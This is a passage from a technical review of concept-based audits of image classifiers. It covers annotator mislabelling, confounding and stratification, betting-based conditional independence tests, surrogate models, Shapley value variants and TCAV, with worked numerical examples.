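$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{k}+\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\log\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

of its expected value. They used at most 2,000 images per subject. With *n* = 2,000, *k* = 100 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.15, three times their usual reporting threshold of 5 points. Of the 15 FairFace associations that they checked on UTKFace, only two are larger than that (AIMv2's surpluses of Asian women and Asian men, at 18.7 and 16.9 points). The bound is conservative, so many of the smaller associations may well have the right sign, and the confidence intervals from resampling are probably a better guide to chance variation. But resampling can't reveal a captioner that makes more mistakes on the top results than on the other images.

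### When the errors depend on the ranking

Suppose 30% of the images show a window, both in the top *k* and in the whole collection, so the target model doesn't favour windows. The captioner detects 90% of the real windows in both sets, but it wrongly reports a window in 5% of the windowless images in the whole collection and in 20% of those in the top *k*.

| | Whole collection | Top *k* |
|---|---|---|
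| True prevalence | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Windows correctly mentioned | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.270 | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.270 |
| Windows invented | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.140 |
| Observed prevalence | 0.305 | 0.410 |

The audit would measure a surplus of 10.5 points when the true surplus is zero. The captioner is far better than chance in both sets, so it meets the condition α > β, but the two values of β no longer cancel. The sign can also be wrong. If only 25% of the top *k* had windows, the true difference would be a deficit of 5 points, but the observed share would be 0.375 and the audit would measure a surplus of 7 points. A larger collection would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

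This can happen when the captioner's mistakes depend on something that also affects the ranking, such as the type of scene. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked generative models whether objects were present in everyday photographs. Qwen2-VL-7B wrongly answered "yes" 2.1% of the time when the absent object was chosen at random, and 13.2% of the time when it was typical of the scene, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game. For Molmo-7B-D, the rates were 14.4% and 38.8%.

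If a search ranked such scenes highest, and the rest of the collection resembled the random case, Qwen2-VL-7B's two rates would produce a false surplus of about 8 points for an object with a true prevalence of 30%. This estimate is probably too high for an ordinary audit, because Khayatan and colleagues deliberately picked the most plausible absent object for each image and asked about it by name, whereas a captioner chooses what to mention.

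True-positive rates can vary in the same way. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports that scene context helps models name objects that belong in the scene and interferes with naming those that don't. A captioner might therefore miss a larger share of laptops in kitchens than in offices.

Better captioners should reduce the problem. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent multimodal language models rarely describe objects that aren't there. Older captioning models made this error more often, and significantly more on one image set than on another. Parent and colleagues mostly used BLIP, a 2022 captioner of the older type.

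The annotator and the target may also respond to the same visual cue. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) gives the example of an annotator that reports "boat" whenever it detects the texture of water. If the target responds to water, an audit using this annotator will find an association with boats. The risk is presumably greatest when the two models share training data or a vision encoder.

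Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested how much systematic labelling errors harm simple concept detectors, using synthetic pictures of shapes with known colours, forms and textures. Detectors trained with a quarter of the labels flipped at random were still 98% accurate, because the errors averaged out. Detectors trained on labels from CLIP were 56% accurate, and those trained on labels from another model, DINOv3, were 58% accurate. The comparison doesn't hold the number of wrong labels fixed, so part of the gap may come from CLIP making more mistakes than the random flipping introduced. But CLIP's errors, unlike the random errors, were correlated with the image features on which the detectors were trained.

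Parent and colleagues partly address this worry. They repeated the analysis with two newer captioners, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, and report "broad sign agreement" between the results. On jewellery photographs with known labels such as "ring" and "necklace", and on photographs labelled "happy", the captioners' frequencies also tracked the true ones closely. This is fairly convincing evidence for rings and necklaces, which are the main subject of their photographs. It is weaker evidence for background objects, which had no true labels and for which all three captioners might invent the same plausible details.

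### The vocabulary and the probe set

Even with perfect labels, the auditor would still have to choose which concepts to label and in which images. An audit can report only concepts in its vocabulary, so if the model relies on a concept outside it, the audit may report a correlated one instead. SPELUNKA has no fixed vocabulary, but it drops any term that occurs fewer than ten times in a dataset.

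Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed how much the choice of probe set matters even with ground-truth labels. They took a classifier of 365 kinds of scene and fitted a simple formula that predicted its answers from the objects in each image, separately on two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The concepts with the most weight for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard on ADE20k, and plaything and road on Pascal. "Dog" was among the top concepts for "corn field" on Pascal but not on ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

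The classifier was the same both times, so it alone can't explain the differences. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the target's training data. Such a set is useful for describing how the model behaves on familiar images, but less useful for finding out what the model relies on, because it will also reproduce the training data's correlations.

They also question whether the model could plausibly have learned the concepts in such explanations. The explanation for "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but simple classifiers recognised each of these less well than a scene classifier recognised bathrooms. If a model can't recognise screen doors, it can't be using them to recognise bathrooms. The test is sensible, but the comparison was uneven because the scene classifier was a whole network trained for its task, while the concept classifiers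 were linear models on top of features from a network trained for something else. Some concepts may therefore be easier to learn than they appeared.

More recent work has looked at whether automatic labels are valid for a given vocabulary and set of images. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three automatic annotators with reference labels for images of synthetic 3D shapes, celebrity faces and birds. They measured precision (how often a reported concept is present) and recall (how often the annotator reports a concept that is present), averaged over concepts.

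| Annotator | Shapes: precision / recall | Faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA (a generative model) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No annotator was best on all three datasets. Grounding DINO did very well on birds and poorly on faces, so an auditor can't assume that an annotator that is accurate on one kind of image will be accurate on another. The shapes have simple properties such as "red", which these models can surely recognize in other images. Debole and colleagues suggest that the shape images were too unlike the training data. They also warn against using a vocabulary written by a language model without reviewing it, because some of the concepts in such lists are irrelevant or not visible.

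### Checking the labels

**Expert labels.** The most direct check is to have people label a sample of images, drawn separately from each of the sets that the audit compares. The auditor can then estimate α and β for each set and correct the observed prevalence:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}}-\beta}{\alpha-\beta}$$

In the window example, this gives (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.30 for the whole collection and (0.410 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.30 for the top *k*, so the false surplus disappears. When the top set has only 100 images, it may be simpler to label all of them by hand for the few concepts the audit reports.

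People make mistakes too, especially with long lists. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, online participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 concepts to check, but 57% when they had 32. Some people may also agree with whatever they are shown. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a good control for this, in which annotators checked lists of ten concepts against icons. They marked 0.68 concepts per list as missing, compared with 8.36 when the lists were random. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) uses a similar control, in which art historians rate randomly chosen concepts mixed in with those a model associates with a painting's style.

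Looking at the top-scoring images is quick and catches gross errors. Two dermatologists confirmed that the images with the highest MONET scores for "erythema" showed red skin. In another case, the label "purpura" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin) picked out ink. But the top ten or thirty images out of 71,242 are the easiest cases, and MONET's audits compare means over all the images. Looking at images from the middle of the range, and from both of the sets being compared, would be more informative. Viewers will also disagree about what the images have in common. In *CBM-Bench* (2026), 45 people judged from highlighted image regions whether each of 60 concepts mixed several things together. Their agreement was 0.698, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

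Comparing an annotator's labels with a second annotator's reveals errors where the two disagree, but can miss mistakes they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors agreed. The questions were text, so the rate may differ for images, but the result is a reason to prefer a second annotator with a different design and different training data, and to check both against some human labels.

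An auditor can score synonyms such as "red", "erythema" and "pinkish" separately and compare the results. If the scores are similar, the result probably doesn't depend on one word, but the scores don't count as separate findings. The reddish terms listed for the Barcelona classifier's worst cluster, for example, could all reflect the same warm lighting. MONET averages over several sentence templates and, for some concepts, several terms, which makes a score less dependent on one wording but also hides disagreements between wordings.

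Nonsense phrases show how large an association can be when there is no concept behind it. An auditor might add 200 of them to the vocabulary and take seriously only the real concepts that score above nearly all of them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name in a classifier with phrases such as "bird pizza". The classifier could still predict correctly from one or two of these concepts because the annotator had looked for each phrase only in images of particular classes, so the labels revealed the class. An audit's labels could leak information in the same way if the annotator sees the target model's answers or the correct ones.

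Schmalwasser and colleagues likewise found that classifiers built on random, meaningless concepts were nearly as accurate on an object-recognition test as those built on the same number of named ones. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the concepts' names fit the images. Someone has to look at the images to find cases where the annotator attached a real word to the wrong feature, as with "purpura" and ink, because a comparison with random words wouldn't reveal them.

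## Can observed associations be adjusted to show what a model uses?

Features that occur together with a concept can confound its association with a model's outputs, even when the concept labels are perfect. If the auditor has scored those features too, simple arithmetic can sometimes separate their effects from the concept's. It needs only outputs and concept scores, so it works with query-only access.

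### The confounding formula

Take the pneumonia model that Janizek and colleagues describe, which may or may not respond to a hospital's marker in the corner of a chest X-ray. Let *O* = 1 when the X-ray shows a lung opacity (a cloudy area) and *M* = 1 when it shows the marker. Suppose the model's output is

$$f = c + a\,O + b\,M$$

so that *a* is the effect of an opacity and *b* is the effect of the marker. The model relies on the marker if *b* isn't zero. The mean output is *c* + *a*·P(*O*=1|*M*=1) + *b* on X-rays with the marker, and *c* + *a*·P(*O*=1|*M*=0) on those without it. Subtracting one from the other gives the association:

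$$E[f \mid M=1] - E[f \mid M=0] = b + a\,[P(O=1 \mid M=1) - P(O=1 \mid M=0)]$$

The auditor wants to estimate *b*. The rest of the observed association is confounding, which equals the effect of an opacity on the model's output multiplied by how much more common opacities are in marked X-rays than in unmarked ones. It disappears only if the model ignores opacities or if they are equally common in both groups.

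Let *c* = 0.45 and *a* = 0.5, and suppose the probe set has 100 marked X-rays, 80 with an opacity, and 100 unmarked X-rays, 20 with an opacity. The bracketed term is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so confounding adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 regardless of the marker's own effect.

| True effect of the marker, *b* | Mean output with marker | Mean output without marker | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.55 | +0.30 |
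| −0.1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| −0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

As with the bicycle classifier and cars, the association can be a false alarm (*b* = 0) or have the wrong sign (*b* = −0.1). The case *b* = −0.3 is probably worse, because the model relies heavily on the marker but the auditor would have no reason to examine it. A false alarm would at least get a follow-up test. Collecting more X-rays from the same hospitals wouldn't correct these errors, since the audit would converge to these same values.

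### Comparing like with like

The obvious remedy is stratification, which here means comparing marked with unmarked X-rays separately among those with an opacity and those without.

| *b* | With opacity: marked / unmarked | Without opacity: marked / unmarked | Difference in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.35 / 0.45 | −0.1 |
| −0.3 | 0.65 / 0.95 | 0.15 / 0.45 | −0.3 |

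Each comparison recovers *b* exactly, because all the X-rays in a group have the same value of *O*. In real data the differences vary between groups, and the auditor averages them according to how common each group is:

$$\sum_{o} P(O=o)\,\big(E[f \mid M=1, O=o] - E[f \mid M=0, O=o]\big)$$

A linear regression of the output on *O* and *M* would give the same answer in this example. MA-MONET applies the same idea more roughly by pairing similar-looking clusters, but it doesn't list what the pairing holds fixed.

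The adjusted figure equals the causal effect if, within each group, the marked and unmarked X-rays don't differ in anything else that affects the output. An auditor can't verify this from the probe set alone, because the X-rays might differ in a feature that nobody scored.

### When the confounder is missing

Auditors usually have the diagnosis for each image, so the easiest adjustment is to stratify by diagnosis alone and leave out the visual features. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) did this with skin-lesion classifiers in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. They counted a feature as used if the output still depended on it among images with the same diagnosis. In the simplest of their three tests, they subtracted each diagnosis's mean from both the feature and the output, then correlated what was left. They treated the correlation as significant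 if it exceeded 99% of the values from a thousand random shuffles. They concluded that the classifiers used a lesion's asymmetry and border, as dermatologists do, but also the patient's age and skin colour.

But two X-rays with the same diagnosis can still look different. Suppose the hospital with the marker treats sicker patients, so that 95% of its pneumonia X-rays show an opacity, against 70% elsewhere. If an opacity raises a model's output by 0.5, then among pneumonia patients, a model that doesn't use the marker would still have a mean output 0.125 higher on the marked X-rays (0.5 × 0.25).

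Reimers and colleagues tried their method on four features that should be useless for diagnosis, including a lesion's orientation in the image and the image's ID number. Across 23 combinations of classifier and diagnosis, 17 of the 276 test results were significant, while a 1% error rate would produce about three. Twelve of the 17 came from one kernel-based test and only one from simple correlation, so the choice of test matters a lot. Nine of the 17 involved the ID number, which isn't visible in the image. Presumably images from the same source have similar numbers and also look alike in ways that affect the output. If so, the classifier is responding to how images from that source look, and the method attributes that response to the ID number.

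The pattern of associations can sometimes show that a confounder is missing. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, apply causal discovery to the concepts and the target's predictions. The algorithm they use, FCI, starts by linking every variable to every other, then deletes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or when some of the others are held fixed. It uses the remaining links to work out whether a concept causes the prediction, shares a hidden cause with it, or could do either.

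They tested this on 5,000 simulated images of bars, circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles affected the label, but circles and horizontal bars both made rectangles more likely. They trained a neural network that reached 81% accuracy on the images, then left circles out of the list of concepts. FCI correctly classed vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's predictions, and rectangles as sharing a hidden cause with those predictions.

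The horizontal bars make this possible. They increase the number of rectangles, so if rectangles affected the predictions, horizontal bars would be associated with the predictions too, even among images with the same vertical bars. They aren't, so the association between rectangles and the predictions must have another source. An auditor of X-rays would need something similar, such as a change in hospital policy that put the marker on more X-rays without changing which patients were X-rayed. A probe set collected for another purpose may not include any such variation.

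Sani and colleagues also applied the method to a pneumonia classifier, using 120 X-rays with pneumonia and 119 without, the latter chosen from those whose reports listed no findings. Of seven findings from the radiologists' reports, the algorithm most consistently picked out atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lung) as causes or possible causes. Sani and colleagues call this reassuring because these findings are clinically relevant. But in this sample, none of the seven could occur without pneumonia, and the signs of pneumonia itself weren't on the list of concepts. A network that responded only to those signs might well have produced similar results.

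The method also assumes faithfulness, meaning that two effects never cancel exactly. The marker with *b* = −0.3 violates this assumption. If the model replies "pneumonia" with probability *f*, it does so for 55% of X-rays with the marker and 55% of those without it. The algorithm would treat the reply as independent of the marker and delete the link between them.

### When the confounder is badly scored

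Adjusting for the right confounder removes only part of the confounding if the annotator model often mislabels it. Suppose that *b* = 0 and that the annotator is right about opacities 80% of the time, whether or not there is a marker. Among the X-rays it labels as showing an opacity, an opacity is actually present in 94% of those with a marker but only 50% of those without. Stratifying by these labels therefore reduces the association only from 0.30 to 0.22. An annotator with 90% accuracy would reduce it to 0.14, and one with 70% accuracy to 0.27.

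Those accuracies aren't pessimistic. Assuming the same normal curves as before, MONET's mean AUROC on skin concepts corresponds to an accuracy of about 70% at the cut-off where the two error rates are equal. Adjusting for the raw score instead of a yes-or-no label should work somewhat better. Still, when an auditor reports that an association "survived adjustment for opacity", the reason may only be that the annotator is bad at finding opacities.

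Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, show in simulations that the bias from an unobserved confounder doesn't shrink as the number of examples grows. To correct for this bias, they use the class label as an instrumental variable, which is a variable related to the feature of interest but not to the confounder. They replace each image's concept labels with the average for its class, which removes any variation unrelated to the class. The method may be useful for bird photographs, where 112 of 312 attributes were easier to predict from the image than from the species, a possible sign of noise or irrelevant context.

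However, the method assumes that the confounder is independent of the class, whereas shortcuts are a problem because they correlate with the class. A marker that is more common on pneumonia X-rays is still more common for that class after averaging, so the correction would keep it. The correction could also remove a harmless background feature that varies equally in both classes.

### Too little overlap, and effects that vary

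Stratification requires X-rays that have one feature without the other. If every X-ray with an opacity had a marker and no other X-ray did, there would be nothing to compare. Near-perfect correlation makes the adjusted estimate much less precise. If other features make the output vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, the estimate's standard error is about 0.035 with the 80–20 split above. If 98 of the marked X-rays and 2 of the unmarked ones had an opacity, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the four X-rays with only one of the two features. Its standard error would be about 0.10, too large to reliably tell *b* = −0.1 from zero.

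The problem grows quickly with the number of concepts, since twenty yes-or-no concepts divide a probe set into more than a million groups, most of them empty. In an experiment on bird photographs, Sani and colleagues merged 312 attributes into 26, partly because some combinations rarely or never occurred. Regression can produce an estimate where there are no images to compare, but only by assuming that the concepts' effects are additive.

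A marker's effect on the output will often differ between X-rays with and without an opacity. Suppose the marker raises the output by 0.2 on X-rays without an opacity and lowers it by 0.2 on those with one. In the probe set above, where half the X-rays have an opacity, the adjusted average is zero. In a set where 90% have an opacity, it is −0.16. Both averages are correct, but neither shows that the effect reverses, so the auditor would learn more from the two separate differences.

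Adjusting for too many concepts can instead hide a feature the model uses. If the vocabulary contains "red", "erythema" and "pinkish", holding two of them fixed leaves little variation in the third. Each may then appear irrelevant, even if the model relies heavily on redness.

### Testing one concept given all the others

When there are too many concepts to stratify by, an auditor can test whether the output is independent of one concept's score, given the scores of the others. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, developed such tests for image classifiers. (The conference version is called *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*.) They write *Ŷ* for the output, *Z*ⱼ for the score of concept *j* and *Z*₋ⱼ for the scores of the other concepts, and use ⊥ to mean "is independent of". They test three null hypotheses:

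- **Global:** *Ŷ* ⊥ *Z*ⱼ. Across the probe set, the output is unrelated to the concept.
- **Global conditional:** *Ŷ* ⊥ *Z*ⱼ | *Z*₋ⱼ. The concept adds no information about the output once the other scores are known.
- **Local conditional:** For a single image, adding the concept's observed score to a chosen set of other observed scores doesn't change the distribution of the output.

In their example, a classifier's output for "dog" is associated with "stick" across many photographs but is independent of "stick" given "tail" and "paws". A global test would flag "stick", but the conditional test should not.

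The tests are set up as bets against the null hypothesis. For the global conditional version, the procedure is:

1. Take an image, with its output and all its concept scores.
2. Draw a substitute score for concept *j* from the scores that are typical of images with the same other scores. Don't use the output in choosing it.
3. Use the earlier images to build a function ρ that tends to be higher for real combinations of output and scores than for combinations with a substitute.
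4. Compute the payoff κ = tanh(ρ(real) − ρ(substitute)), which lies between −1 and 1.
5. Stake a fraction *v* of the current wealth *K*, which starts at 1, and update it:

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\,\kappa_t)$$

6. Reject the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. Otherwise go on to the next image.

If the null hypothesis is true, nothing distinguishes the real score from the substitute, so the bettor can't expect to make money. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If the output does depend on the concept, the wealth tends to grow. With a steady gain of 10% per image, it reaches 20 after 32 images, and with a gain of 2% it takes 152. Teneggi and Sulam therefore rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects the null hypothesis.

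Testing many concepts at once calls for a stricter threshold. Teneggi and Sulam control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejected null hypotheses that are true. With *m* concepts, the threshold for the *s*-th rejection is *m*/(α*s*). For 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first concept must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200, and so on down to 20 for the last. These thresholds control the false discovery rate even if the concepts are correlated.

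The global and global conditional tests use only outputs and scores, so an auditor with query-only access could run them with scores from a separate annotator. The local test needs access to the model's internal vectors because it feeds newly sampled vectors to the classifier.

### What a rejection implies

Teneggi and Sulam checked their tests on a network that counts coloured digits in an image. In the images they generated, the number of red threes depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, which depended on the number of blue zeros. The output tested was the predicted number of red threes. Given the other digits, blue zeros should add no information about that number, and with a suitable kernel the test rarely rejected this null hypothesis but did reject those for orange threes and green fives. With a linear kernel, the test almost never rejected any null hypothesis, and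 with only 100 images, blue twos, which are irrelevant, ranked above green fives.

The test recovers the structure of the data, but it probably doesn't show which digits the network uses. The network's counts were more than 99% accurate, whereas guessing the number of red threes from the other digits would be right only about 90% of the time. The network must therefore use the red threes themselves, and if it simply counts them, changing a green five wouldn't change its output. The output would still be statistically dependent on green fives, because images with more green fives tend to have more red threes. The confounder is the number of red threes, which wasn't among the concepts. Teneggi and Sulam criticise a saliency map for highlighting only the red threes, but the map may well be right about what the network relies on.

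Rejecting the global conditional null hypothesis means that the output carries information about the concept's score beyond what the other listed scores provide. Reliance on the concept would explain this, but so would a confounder that is unlisted or badly scored. The test's 5% error rate doesn't rule out such confounders, because it applies only when the null hypothesis is true. In the example of the ignored marker and the annotator with 80% accuracy, the output is still statistically associated with the marker given the opacity label, so a test with enough X-rays would almost always reject. The substitutes can also cause false rejections if the auditor draws them from a poor estimate of the right distribution.

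Failing to reject the null hypothesis is also hard to interpret, because the probe set may be too small or another concept may already carry the same information.

In their tests of a dual-encoder model on photographs, Teneggi and Sulam computed both the class output and the concept score from the same image vector. Two such numbers are unlikely to be exactly independent, so with enough images the test would probably reject independence for nearly every concept. How quickly the test rejects is therefore more informative than whether it rejects.

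One study tested eight vision-language models on photographs of 50 animal species, using 20 attributes per species, ten that the species has and ten that it lacks. It compared each method's ten highest-ranked attributes with the ten that the species has. The global test scored 0.65 on the F1 measure, where 1 is a perfect match, and the conditional test scored 0.57. Choosing ten attributes at random would score 0.50 on average, so the conditional test was only slightly better than chance. For one CLIP model, the conditional test ranked "plankton" as the top concept for giant pandas.

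The test may still have worked here, because it counts effects in either direction and a model could reasonably take signs of the sea as evidence against a panda. But the result shows that an animal's attributes are a poor standard for checking whether the test has found what a model uses. The rankings for different models agreed moderately well, at 0.50 for the global test and 0.46 for the conditional one on a scale from −1 to 1. That could be because the models work similarly, or because they were all tested on the same photographs.

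### Predicting the output from concept scores

Another way to adjust for many concepts at once is to train a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the target's outputs from the concept scores, and treat its weights as measures of importance. In a linear surrogate, each weight is an association adjusted for all the other concepts. Given both *O* and *M*, a surrogate for the X-ray model would recover *a* and *b* exactly. Given only *M*, it would give the ignored marker a weight of 0.30.

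A developer builds a post-hoc concept bottleneck model by inserting a concept layer into an existing network and training a new classifier on it. Teneggi and Sulam object that the weights explain the new classifier, not the original. In their animal experiment, the replacement was 95.1% accurate and the original models 99.5%. These classifiers also usually learn from the true labels rather than the original model's answers, so their weights partly describe the data.

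Accurate predictions don't make a surrogate's weights trustworthy, because meaningless concepts can predict almost as well as named ones, as Schmalwasser and colleagues found. To see why, suppose a network's internal state consists of two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and its output is *h*₁. Make up two meaningless scores:

$$s_1 = 0.6\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2 \qquad s_2 = 0.8\,h_1 - 0.6\,h_2$$

Then 0.6*s*₁ + 0.8*s*₂ equals *h*₁ exactly. The surrogate will be perfect, and if somebody labels the scores "ink" and "hair", it will appear to show that the network relies on both. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the internal vectors of a network with a linear final classifier vary in only *m* dimensions, *m* random mixtures are enough to reconstruct them and reproduce the network's answers.

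They also devised a way to expose the problem using their synthetic shapes, which fall into 36 classes. For each set of concept detectors, they compared a trained classifier with a fixed rule that works out the class from the concepts, as a person would ("red, striped and square" means class "red striped square").

| Source of the concept detectors | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
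| Correct labels, same kind of picture | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Guessing would give about 0.03. The trained classifiers were almost perfect in every row because they could use any information in the scores, whether or not it matched the names. Correct labels weren't enough either if the detectors were trained on pictures unlike those in the test.

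Most audits have no fixed rule to compare with, since nobody can write down how redness, hair and ink combine to give a diagnosis. A more practical check is to fit a second surrogate to the same number of random directions in the annotator's vector space. If it predicts the target about as well as the surrogate fitted to the named concepts, the first surrogate's accuracy is not evidence that the target uses those concepts.

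### True to the model or true to the data

A long-running dispute about feature attribution, the task of dividing a prediction among its inputs, turns on whether a method should give credit to a feature that the model ignores. It concerns Shapley values, which come from game theory. To compute them, one reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages the changes over every possible order. But there are two ways to calculate the expected output when only a set *S* of features is known:

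$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = E[f \mid x_S] \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f \mid do(x_S)]$$

The observational version averages over cases that have the known values. The interventional version sets those values and lets the other features vary as they do in the whole dataset.

For example, a model that ignores the marker might output 0.95 for a marked X-ray with an opacity, 0.25 above its mean output of 0.70. The interventional method attributes all 0.25 to the opacity. Under the observational method, learning about the marker first raises the expected output from 0.70 to 0.85, since most marked X-rays have an opacity. Learning about the marker after the opacity changes nothing. The marker is credited with the average of these two contributions, 0.075, and the opacity with the remaining 0.175.

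*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) recounts critics' objections to both versions. Janzing and colleagues, and separately Sundararajan and Najmi, pointed out that the observational version credits features the model doesn't use. Frye and colleagues objected that the interventional version evaluates the model on "impossible data points", with combinations of features that never occur. Kumar and colleagues considered the existence of two versions an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values in general.

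Chen and colleagues argue that the two versions suit different questions, and that the choice depends on the application. They call interventional values "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data". To show the difference, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. The observational method gave credit to body mass index, which wasn't an input, because it is correlated with the inputs.

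They argue for interventional values with the example of an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then changed up to ten of them to the average, in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the other. The argument is sound, but the experiment adds little to it, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

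For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it also credited genes the model had dropped, which would help a biologist looking for genes to test. But the interventional ranking improved when they used a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. The biologist could therefore choose a better model instead and still use an attribution that is true to it.

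Later work has mostly kept the distinction without settling on one version. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) considers both useful, but considers observational values better suited to models with highly correlated inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial, and compares the two versions on four prediction tasks using US census data.

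An auditor testing whether a model relies on a concept should use an attribution that is true to the model, as Chen and colleagues recommend for most explanations of AI systems. But the associations in a concept audit are observational, and so is Teneggi and Sulam's local test. That test compares the distributions of outputs with and without the concept, and the means of these distributions are the corresponding values of *v*ₒbₛ.

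The interventional version is much harder to compute for images. A loan model has an input for income, but an X-ray model has inputs only for pixels, so an auditor has to produce a new image to set a concept. The auditor could avoid this by computing interventional values on a surrogate that takes concepts as inputs, but those values would describe the surrogate rather than the target model. If the surrogate had no score for opacity, the marker's interventional value on a marked X-ray would be 0.15, even though the target model does not use the marker.

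## How accurate are concept audits when the answer is known?

Nobody knows for certain which features a commercial diagnostic model uses, so an unexpected concept on an audit's list could be a discovery or a mistake. To find out how often such lists are wrong, researchers train models on data they designed and measure directly what each model responds to.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images of a single coloured bar. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red, and the rest were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. When they changed only a bar's colour, the prediction stayed the same, so the causal concept effect of colour was 0. They also ran TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a widely used method that measures concepts from inside a network,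 and it gave colour a score of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then repeated the experiment with other splits.

| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | Causal effect of colour | Association | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The associations are close to what one could predict without knowing how colour affects the network. Suppose a network makes no mistakes and the test bars have the same split as the training bars, with equal numbers of each orientation. In the 60/40 case, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, so the association is 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 for the other rows. The association column therefore mostly reflects the images, and its values would be much the same if the network had ignored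 colour in every row.

TCAV was no more accurate, although it uses the network's activations and gradients. It was also inaccurate on photographs. Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object into 60% of bathroom pictures and 40% of shower pictures, then trained a classifier to tell the rooms apart. The object's causal effect was 0.13, but its TCAV score was 0.72.

### How concept activation vectors work

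Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV to answer questions such as how much stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The steps are:

1. Collect images that show the concept (30 can be enough) and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images.
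4. For each zebra photograph *x*, compute the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the "zebra" output *h* rises as the activations *a* move along *v*:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive. This is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the neutral value.

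The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. A network whose output increased very slightly with colour on every image would score 1.0, so a score of 1.0 can be consistent with a causal effect near 0. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a score of 0 is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the concept lowers the output on every image or that it has no effect at all.

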